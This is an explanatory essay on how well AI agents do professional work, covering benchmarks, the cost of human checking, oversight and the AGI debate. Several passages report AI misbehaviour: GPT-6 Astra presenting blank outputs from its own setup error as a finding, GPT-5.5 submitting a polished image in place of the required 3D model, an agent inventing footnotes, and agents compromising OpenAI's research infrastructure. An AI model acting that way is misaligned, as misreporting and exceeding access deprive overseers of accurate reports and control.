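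Both better models and a better test setup contributed to this rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent also acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because the agents doing the work rated it too highly.

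Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8, though both used the new setup. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had only $50, but the larger budget was meant to offset Fable 5's higher prices. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the model.

A client couldn't save money by handing over only the 15.8% of projects that the model does acceptably, because she doesn't know in advance which ones they are. If Fable 5 spent its whole budget on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950 ($150 divided by 0.158), more than the $600 that clients paid people. The actual cost is lower because most projects finish under budget, but someone would also have to look through all the failures.

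Looking through them is skilled work. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried to save money with an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On the newer ones, it was far too generous:

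| Model | Automation rate, human judges | Automation rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress. But its scores implied that GPT-5.5 could do almost three times as many projects as it actually could. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails because checking such work requires operating professional software, which the agents are still worst at.

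The Remote Labor Index also gives a reason to be cautious about time horizons. METR's method relies on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. On the index, the success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer, and if anything rises slightly. The models can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A 50% time horizon may describe software work well, but it would mean very little for this mixture of projects.

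### APEX-Agents and JobBench

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model the information it needs and not much else. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, mixes that information in with other files. A model might have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a file system that also holds another client's documents and privacy laws from elsewhere. The model can't search the web. Brand and Burnham think this clutter makes the test more realistic, though they can't say whether real offices are cluttered in the same way.

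Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score of 30% in February 2026. The tasks are hard partly by design, because the task writers used AI models to help increase the difficulty. The setup may also have held the models back, because they had to manage 79 tools, many of which only repackage common programming tools that the models could probably have used better directly.

JobBench also provides a folder of mixed files, but it selects work that people say they would like to delegate rather than the work worth the most money. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 36 models, with 45.9%. Neither benchmark's figure covers the strongest models of late 2026, which would very likely score higher.

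### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work. In the first test, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks from his job and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI agent to do it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rebuilt the interactive website for one of Epoch's economic models. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data Ho gave it. He gave it two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, then decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch. The remaining task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and its newsletter platform, which takes Ho about two hours and is mostly tedious. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied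 the main text to the newsletter but made up the footnotes.

Ho found it odd that AI did worst on the dullest task. METR's results may explain this, since time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the model has to work from what it sees on a screen. A five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes. The same weakness probably lowers scores on the Remote Labor Index, where much of the work requires programs with a graphical interface.

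**October 2026.** Epoch then built a proper set of tests, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. It has 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models each had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get.

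Epoch graded the results by hand against a list of requirements that it would expect an employee's work to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. The leading commercial models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

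One of the failures came in a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, and in 22% of the runs the tested model reached the limit before it gave any answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Most researchers have made a mistake like the low limit at some time. Presenting the blanks as a finding is much worse, because the write-up would look sensible to a reader who never opened the raw results.

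In another task, Fable 5.1 designed a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch's style. It put in so much information that the graphic communicated nothing clearly. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

The models met the standard on one task that the results leave out. Hong and colleagues removed this task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Keeping the task would presumably have raised the average.

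In November 2026, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The best result in the tests came from two Claude models, which analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor whom Epoch might hire. That must be a lower standard than the one for employees.

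In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which limits the gains from telling a model to check and improve its output. The critic on the Remote Labor Index did help, but it had a client's brief to check against. A model can use a brief to spot a missing file, but a brief wouldn't help it recognise that the finding it chose to emphasise is uninteresting.

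The 17-point gap is surprising because GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195*. GPT-6.2 Astra even comes first on another test of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, finance and law. They think GDPval was wrong to pick occupations by their share of the economy, since a top model isn't worth its price in many jobs. An employer choosing between the two models for "professional work" can therefore find evidence for either, and would do better to try both on her own tasks.

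If Epoch used the same tasks and grading in both rounds, Anthropic's Fable line gained 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's Astra line gained none. With so few tasks and a single attempt at each, some of this difference could be luck. Hong's finding that every model fell short on every task is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on exact averages.

### What a rubric score of 65% means

Suppose a research report has to meet 20 requirements and a model's draft meets 13. The draft scores 65%, but Epoch couldn't publish it. Hong and colleagues write that any of the work behind that average would be sent back for revision or rejected if a person handed it in. Epoch could safely leave the task to the AI only if it scored 100%.

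Although the average was 65%, Epoch could not hand over any of the tasks. Its results are closer to those of a model that gets about two-thirds of the way through every task than to those of one that does 65% of the tasks perfectly and gets nowhere on the rest. The second model would have the same average, but Epoch could hand over the tasks it did perfectly right away.

The score doesn't measure how much labour the AI saves, either, because the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled with the harder part, turning them into runnable experiments. A reader also can't tell which third of a draft is wrong without checking all of it. Ho's forty comments probably took him more time than they saved.

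The rubric score and the automation rate can also rise at very different times. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all 20 is that probability to the 20th power:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

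On these assumptions, a model that improves from 65% to 82% on the rubric still finishes only 2% of assignments, but another 15 points would let it finish more than half. Real mistakes tend to cluster, since a model that misunderstands an assignment will miss many requirements at once, so the true curve should be less steep. But the example shows why steady gains on a rubric might bring little automation for a while and then a great deal in a short time. Hong and colleagues expect something like this as models pass 100% on one task after another. So Fable 5.2's 82% could be further from an employee's standard than it sounds, or models could reach that standard much sooner than the score suggests.

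### Why models can beat experts on GDPval and still fail at Epoch

GPT-5.2 Pro beat professionals on GDPval in early 2026, yet much stronger models failed all of Epoch's tasks that autumn. The results are compatible because the two tests use different standards. GDPval judges decide which of two documents is better, while Epoch's graders decide whether the work is good enough to use. A flawed draft can therefore beat a mediocre human draft on GDPval and still fail by Epoch's standard.

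Human professionals might not meet Epoch's standard on their first attempt. Ho mentions his own articles improve through lots of comments from colleagues, while the models had one attempt and no help. Without a score for new employees who worked under the same conditions, we can't tell how much of the missing 35% is because AI is less capable than people, rather than because the work was a first draft. The failures Epoch describes do suggest a real gap, since a competent researcher would be unlikely to report 22% blank answers as a discovery.

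Models also have to find out more for themselves at Epoch than in GDPval, where each task comes with a complete description and any files the model needs. At Epoch, a model has to gather context, work out the house style from examples and decide what would interest readers. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI on tax work from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, shows what can go wrong when nobody spells out the whole assignment. A client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

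The AI agent correctly told Anna that she would satisfy the residence requirement for a large tax break on either date. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because she had to have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. If the sale fell through and she took a year to find another buyer, she could have to pay tax on up to $250,000 of profit that would otherwise be exempt. A judge comparing two answers could easily prefer the one without a warning about this if it was clearer, but a tax adviser's employer would want the warning included.

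Some of the difference also comes from how the tasks were chosen. OpenAI wrote GDPval to represent whole occupations, including their routine parts. Epoch chose 11 tasks from one small research organisation and took out the one that a model could do. If it keeps doing this, models will always fail most of the tasks in the set, however good they become. The result that "none met the standard on any task" can fairly be read as showing that models failed at the work Epoch still needs people for, but it doesn't show that they fail at most of the work Epoch does in a week.

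Both tests can be right, because they cover different kinds of work. GDPval shows that if you describe a day's office work completely and supply the materials, a model will often produce a better document than a professional would. Epoch's tests show that a model is much less dependable when the description is incomplete and the result is for publication. Most jobs involve both kinds, in proportions that neither test measures.

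### Would a perfect score mean that AI can do the job?

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents wouldn't show that AI can take over a profession. In all three, the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. The benchmarks don't test how it handles real clients, who change their minds, leave things out and answer questions. Employees also have to know their company's policies and strategy and keep several assignments going at once, which the benchmarks don't test either.

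Brand and Burnham expect high scores on the three benchmarks to change other professions in the way AI agents have changed programming. Agents now write much of the code, and programmers spend less time on it and more on planning, delegating and checking. The same shift in other professions would greatly change how people work, but it would not end those jobs.

Ho explains this by saying that the bottleneck moves. Epoch's staff used to prepare for podcast interviews mainly by thinking of questions. If Claude became better at that than they are, the limiting skill would become asking good follow-up questions, which requires a sense of what listeners will be curious about. Nobody would have listed this as the hard part of the job beforehand. Ho concludes that people who say "this job is just doing Y" and then forecast when AI can do Y will usually expect automation too early.

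Ho expects AI to overcome the last bottlenecks too. In February 2026, he gave even odds that AI would be able to do all three of his tasks by early 2029, and he expected to keep his job for a handful of years after that. If he claimed that the bottleneck would keep moving forever, one could fairly object that nothing could prove this argument wrong, because a defender could always point to some task AI hasn't learned to do. Brand and Burnham claim only that scores, even perfect ones, aren't enough to show that a model can do the whole job. They leave open that a model with perfect scores might well be able to do it.

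To find out, someone would have to test a model on the whole job. ORGWorld's simulated workdays are a step toward this, because the model's duties change during the day. A more convincing test would put a model in a real position for several months, with colleagues who can complain about its work, and compare it with a newly hired person in the same position. That would be slow and expensive, and the model would probably be out of date by the time the results came in.

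## Why does useful AI work still need human checking?

Small error rates add up over a long job, just as they do over the 20 requirements of a research report. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right 99% of the time finishes 82% of such jobs without an error, but at 95% per step it finishes only 36%.

These figures assume that nobody corrects mistakes along the way. If a model errs on 5% of steps but fixes four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong and it finishes 82% of jobs, as many as the more accurate model. If it fixes only half of its errors, it finishes 60%. But a model can also "correct" something that was right. If the model that fixes four out of five errors also spoils 2% of its correct steps, its success rate falls from 82% to 56%.

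When a model can't repair its work reliably, a person has to check it, and her time may cost more than the AI saves.

### When does delegation pay?

Suppose a task takes a person 8 hours and AI does it correctly 65% of the time. She checks the result and does the whole task herself if it is wrong. If the check takes 1 hour and never misses an error, she spends an average of 1 + 0.35 × 8 = 3.8 hours. If the same check takes 6 hours, she spends an average of 8.8 hours, which is longer than doing the task without AI.

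If a task takes a person T hours, checking the AI's work takes c hours and the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected human time is c + (1 − p)T. Delegation saves time only if c is less than pT, which is 5.2 hours for an eight-hour task and a 65% success rate. A better model may help less than a quicker check. For the same task, a model that succeeds 90% of the time but needs six hours of checking takes 6.8 hours of human time, three more than the 65% model with a one-hour check.

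Checkers miss errors, especially when they expect the work to be good. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with drafts that had an error rate of 30%. In 40 reviews, the prompt gave the rate as 3%. Of these reviews, 29 looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. In 40 other reviews, the prompt gave the true rate, all of them looked something up, and no wrong figure got through. The false reassurance saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the prompt valued a wrong figure at 600 minutes of later trouble, so the missed errors added an average of 135 minutes per draft. Every review that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, so the misses were not due to a lack of skill.

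*Counting the Bandages* also gives a rule for when to stop checking. If skipping review is acceptable below an error rate of q, reviewers should keep checking until about 3/q audits in a row find no errors. The rule uses 3 because a system with an error rate of exactly q would pass that many audits only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a check takes one hour and catches every error, and a missed error wastes 100 hours. Skipping the check then saves time on average if the model's error rate is below 1%. Establishing that takes 300 checks in a row that find no errors, or 300 hours of checking. A firm that does a thousand such tasks a month could finish those checks in under two weeks. A firm that does twenty a year would need 15 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. A firm with few tasks may therefore have good reason to keep checking a model that is already reliable enough,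 because it has no practical way to find that out.

### How much do AI companies still steer their agents?

AI generated 75% of new code at Google by spring 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers then reviewed that code. In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end.

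The 88% is a share of changes, not of labour. A change presumably counts whether the human fixed one line or worked on it all day, so human effort per change could fall to a tenth of what it was without affecting the figure.

A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quick run of Gemini 4 releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not go as far as claiming the process runs on its own. Kavukcuoglu's remark is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless a lot changed in a few weeks or he meant something looser than a measured speed-up.

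OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The agents had become more successful since January at the tasks researchers gave them. But people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Some of those successes would presumably have been failures without human help, so a company's own success rate can look better than a time horizon METR measures without such help. But researchers don't only intervene when the AI is failing. They also do so when they change their minds about what they want. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones, which probably removed much of the work that is hardest to judge.

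### What happened at a firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of how AI use affects human checking. It follows 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that colleagues normally review before accepting.

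The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also became larger, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers in the same months and attribute a 1.46-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the rise occurred across the whole company, and AI may have caused part of that too.

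The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company closed most of the gap with automated review:

| Share of pull requests that got... | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a review with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests with a human comment fell by almost half, but there were so many more pull requests that the number with a human comment must have risen by about two thirds. That is only slightly more than the growth in reviewers, so people kept checking at about the same pace as before while the amount of code grew faster.

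The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Either the human review that the company gave up had seldom caught faults serious enough to require a reversal, or the automated reviewers now caught them. This is evidence that some human checking was unnecessary. But people can reverse a bad change only if they notice it, and with less human review they may notice fewer. Bug-fixing pull requests per developer also grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

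### More code, few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The gains shrink at each stage between writing code and publishing a program:

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of AI tool, compared with none |
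|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 180%, which is the increase in coding activity that press reports quote, while releases rose 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links. AI speeds up writing the code, but people still have to review, combine and publish it, and they do this no faster than before.

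If the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The formula for total output is the generalized mean that Fourati applied to AGI scores, with p = −3. In a hypothetical process with one AI stage and one human stage of equal weight, total output rises by 24% if the AI stage produces 2.8 times as much and the human stage stays the same. With infinite output from the AI stage, total output would rise by only 26%.

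The number of releases may understate the gain, though, because a team that publishes once a month could put many more changes into each release without publishing more often. Factors other than checking also hold software back. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. More reviewers would help only with poor quality.

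Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports on a study of more than 700 software firms, where agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of software shipped. A French account, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, attributes this to human review, which took 49% longer and led to nearly twice as many requests for revision. In the company that He and colleagues studied, review time rose by only about 12% when a developer adopted AI. That company automated much of its reviewing, which may be why its output kept growing.

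### Training works best where checking is cheap

AI work may still need human checking partly because developers train models most effectively on tasks whose results a program can check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. A program can score a million attempts at a mathematics problem, but a person who spent half an hour judging each of a million business plans would need about 250 working years, and another judge might disagree with many of the scores.

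This fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly in mathematics and programming. But on one of its four measures, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, progress did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived, even though scoring is also automatic. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, though it also has little data from before the reasoning models. If the result holds up, automatic scoring alone isn't enough to speed up progress, and models may have improved most where they can also try things out as they work.

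AI work is easier to delegate when a program can check the results, because developers can train the model to succeed more often and users can check its work with almost no effort. In the formula above, p goes up and c goes down. Without such a program, the model is less reliable and checking its work takes hours. This is why mathematicians could accept an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person can read, if a program had checked it, while a ten-page research report still needs an editor.

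Checking software can be only partly automated. Automatic tests show whether code does what the tests require, but someone still has to decide whether the tests require the right things.

### Do models lack context and memory?

Employees have information that an AI model lacks unless somebody supplies it, such as why the company dropped a product, which customer is angry and what the boss meant by "soon". A study by He and colleagues found that AI adoption raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. Missing information may explain the difference, because old code tends to depend on decisions that nobody wrote down. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the real cause.

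Every's *After Automation* (2026) describes the same problem at Every, a company of almost 30 people that publishes writing about AI and builds software with it. Every gave each employee a personal agent but soon dropped the idea, because the agents became outdated when nobody maintained them. An agent in its customer service system did better with routine requests. In one week in May, it closed 81 of 202 support conversations without a human. For complex work, people at Every frame the task and then judge the result, which they call the human "sandwich".

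Every goes further and argues that this dependence is permanent, because models learn from work that people have already done, while people know what needs doing now. This doesn't follow, because a model with access to a company's messages, sales figures and complaints would have a good deal of information about what needs doing now. Every also concedes that models can take up a person's perspective once prompted with it. Much of the problem may therefore be that companies haven't put their knowledge into a form that an agent can use.

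People who are new to a project also lack context, which is why METR's contractors took so much longer than the maintainers of its software. But newcomers need less supervision as the months pass, while an agent without lasting memory may need the same correction in its fiftieth week as in its first. Developers can partly fix this by having the agent keep notes, but someone has to check that the notes are accurate and up to date.

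### Can AI catch its own errors?

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes AI agents for science as "detecting and correcting errors" as they work, and long tasks would hardly be possible without this ability. The harder errors to catch are those the model mistakes for correct work, such as the blank answers that GPT-6 Astra presented to Epoch AI as a discovery.

A second model can help, but less than one might expect. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, together they miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but the full 20% if they have the same blind spots. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides some evidence about which case is more realistic, based on 45 expert scientists' assessments of human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4% of the time,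 compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI and 20.9% for two AI reviewers.

Human reviewers bring more variety than extra AI reviewers do. Still, when AI reviewers raised a point that no human had, experts judged it correct 81.8% of the time. Replacing one person on a panel with a model hardly reduces variety, because a human and an AI overlap hardly more than two humans do. Replacing everyone reduces it much more. Three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46% of the panel's specific criticisms.

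The results suggest that a person can be worth keeping as a checker even if she is no better than the model, as long as she makes different mistakes. They are about shared criticisms of papers, though, which aren't quite the same as shared blind spots, and criticising a paper is different from finding a bug.

### Do models lack judgment?

Two results from autumn 2026 contradict the broad version of the common claim that AI can carry out a task but can't judge what is worth doing or predict what will happen.

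In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Choosing promising experiments is a large part of what researchers mean by good taste. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so if the trend was steady, the best model that December was about a quarter as efficient as the experts.

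Forecasting also requires judgment, and nobody can look up the answers in advance. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that no AI had won it before. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals' lead was 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 in the spring of 2025.

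Models show good judgment on TasteVal and Metaculus, but on METR's judgment tasks and in Epoch AI's work tests, they did worse than people or fell short of what an employer needs. Answers on TasteVal and Metaculus can be checked against experimental data or the outcome of a forecast. When the task is a research report, a reader has to decide whether the main finding is interesting, and no later event will prove her right or wrong. TasteVal and Metaculus also supply the question, so they don't test whether a model would have thought of it or known that it mattered to a particular employer.

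Lack of judgment therefore looks like a poor explanation by itself. Most of the remaining failures of judgment fit the other explanations. Either nobody can score the choice easily enough to train a model on it, or the model doesn't know enough about the people it is working for. In OpenAI's usage data, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its research agents write. This could be because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

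### Oversight that better models would not remove

The checking described so far is meant to produce good work. People also supervise AI so that someone is answerable for the result, or so that a system can't do serious harm. One way to tell these purposes apart is to ask whether the check would continue if the AI never made an honest mistake. An editor who corrects a model's footnotes could stop, but a company still audits an excellent accountant because the audit is also meant to catch fraud.

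*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines human oversight of AI research. It defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, and the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. Better models can narrow this gap by making fewer errors, giving researchers more time to supervise, or serving as monitoring tools.

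Better models can make checking harder. If a model makes a third as many errors per change but produces three times as many changes, reviewers have to find the same number of errors in three times as much code. People who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find those errors. Chan and colleagues add that faster progress can make each decision more consequential, since the next model might bring a larger jump in ability than it would today.

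In the summer of 2026, more capable agents led OpenAI to tighten its controls. On 20 July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that securing and monitoring AI systems will matter much more if they become able to build their own successors.

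Figures on human involvement usually mix these purposes. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and they would probably keep making that decision even if a model could decide better. Kavukcuoglu likewise says Google will never fully drop human oversight. A company that keeps a person in every decision to maintain oversight would report 100% human involvement however good its models were, so the figure doesn't measure what AI is unable to do.

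Human involvement can also be close to a formality. At the company studied by He and colleagues, about half of all pull requests got a human approval without any comment, and this share hardly changed as AI took over writing the code. Such an approval keeps a named person responsible for the change, but it doesn't show that they read the code.

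## Has general intelligence already been reached?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that the leading language models of that time were already AGI. They ask us to judge models by the standard we apply to employees, most of whom need some supervision but are not thought to lack general intelligence because of it. In September, OpenAI's president also said of a newer model much what the commentary had concluded about AGI. Other researchers reject the claim, either because they doubt that the models perform tasks well enough or because they doubt that performing tasks well is what intelligence means.

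### The argument in *Nature*

The argument of Chen and colleagues can be set out in six steps:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Depth means strong performance in them. Clear cases, above all people, show how much is enough.
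3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should not demand more of a machine than we demand of a person.
5. Language models behave in ways that would be more than enough evidence in a person.
6. So language models have general intelligence.

Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, says it does not require a system to be perfect (experts make mistakes in their own fields), master every cognitive task, work the way a human brain does, or surpass people. Chen's summary of the conclusion about large language models (LLMs) is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." General intelligence has no exact threshold, but we can recognise clear cases without one, such as a pocket calculator, which lacks general intelligence however well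 it calculates.

The evidence for general intelligence comes in three levels. The first is holding an adequate conversation. The second is winning gold medals at academic olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasoning competently about creative and practical matters. The third is making revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever do. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two.

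The evidence cited for the first level is a Turing test from March 2025, in which people held text conversations and judged who was human. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. They would have taken a perfect imitation for a human only as often as they did real people, so GPT-4.5 must have differed from people in some way that the judges mistook for a sign of humanity. The test shows that the model could fool the judges, which is weaker than showing that it could do what people do.

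The evidence for the second level is stronger. An excerpt in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* mentions a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems that models helped mathematicians prove, and scientific hypotheses that later experiments confirmed. After AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026, the fifth step is easier to defend than it was in February.

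Chen and colleagues also answer about ten objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of them. One objection is that a language model has no body, and they reply that we would think an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio. Another is that it has no goals of its own, and they reply that the Oracle of Delphi, if it answered every question correctly, would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. They accept that models need far more examples than children do, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays just as well as one who took one year. They also point out that models are not alone in asserting falsehoods, since people have false memories and often assert them with confidence.

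The chess reply is the best of these, because having an ability is different from having acquired it efficiently. But it would not satisfy Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The reply about false memories is weaker. One reader of Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can roughly describe the limits of her knowledge, while a model's errors are much harder to predict.

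Answering the objections one at a time also makes the case for general intelligence look stronger than it is. For each thing a model lacks, one can find or imagine a person who lacks it too. Stephen Hawking could barely move, and some people with amnesia form no new memories. But it is hard to think of anyone who has never had a body, never starts anything unprompted and forgets each conversation when it ends. We might still call such a person intelligent, but we would not expect her to manage as an ordinary adult.

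### Does success on benchmarks carry over?

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro reply that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that success on fixed tasks can't establish this. Companies now train models on benchmark questions or close imitations of them. Some medical models still give correct answers when testers remove information the models should need, which suggests that they were getting the answers from something other than the patient's condition. The same models become unstable when the cases change slightly.

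They support this with a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often gave the same ratings. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the input described the matter as uncertain. The matching ratings had hidden a difference in how people and models responded to evidence. Marcus and his co-authors compare this with a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people. The pigeons could do this with new photographs too, but nobody took that as proof that they reason flexibly.

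The economic evidence in their reply is less persuasive. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so low returns could be due to weak models or slow firms. Their remarks on mathematics are also out of date. When they wrote, AI had solved some of Paul Erdős's problems, and they pointed out that a few had stayed open only because they were obscure, which isn't true of the Riemann hypothesis.

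Their strongest point, that models depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes, has held up well. Epoch AI found the same dependence in its own office in November 2026, when models were much better.

Marcus and his co-authors also say that similar behaviour, by itself, gives no insight into whether the underlying process supports judgment or reliable generalization. This goes too far, because the news study is itself a study of behaviour. It found the difference by varying the evidence and looking at confidence as well as verdicts. The study undermines relying on a narrow sample of behaviour, and a wider sample can correct that problem.

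### Does it matter how a system produces its answers?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous, argues that no amount of good behaviour could be enough for intelligence. A machine could pass any typed test by looking up its replies in a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Intelligence must therefore depend partly on how the replies are produced.

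The table would be too large to exist. With 30 symbols, there are about 10⁷³⁸ different texts of 500 characters, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says, rightly, that it is beside the point because the example is about what "intelligent" means. But if no such table can exist, good conversation is still excellent evidence that something other than a table is producing it. Maudlin replies that once we know an unintelligent system could hold a good conversation in principle, we still have to find out how small such a system can be, and that language models show it can be quite small. This reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

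He has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the table. We judge fruit in a shop by a quick look. If we learned that a lot of people had been making convincing imitations, a quick look would no longer be enough, and checking more carefully wouldn't be prejudice. In the same way, knowing that a human produced an answer without a phone is relevant evidence about what the answer shows.

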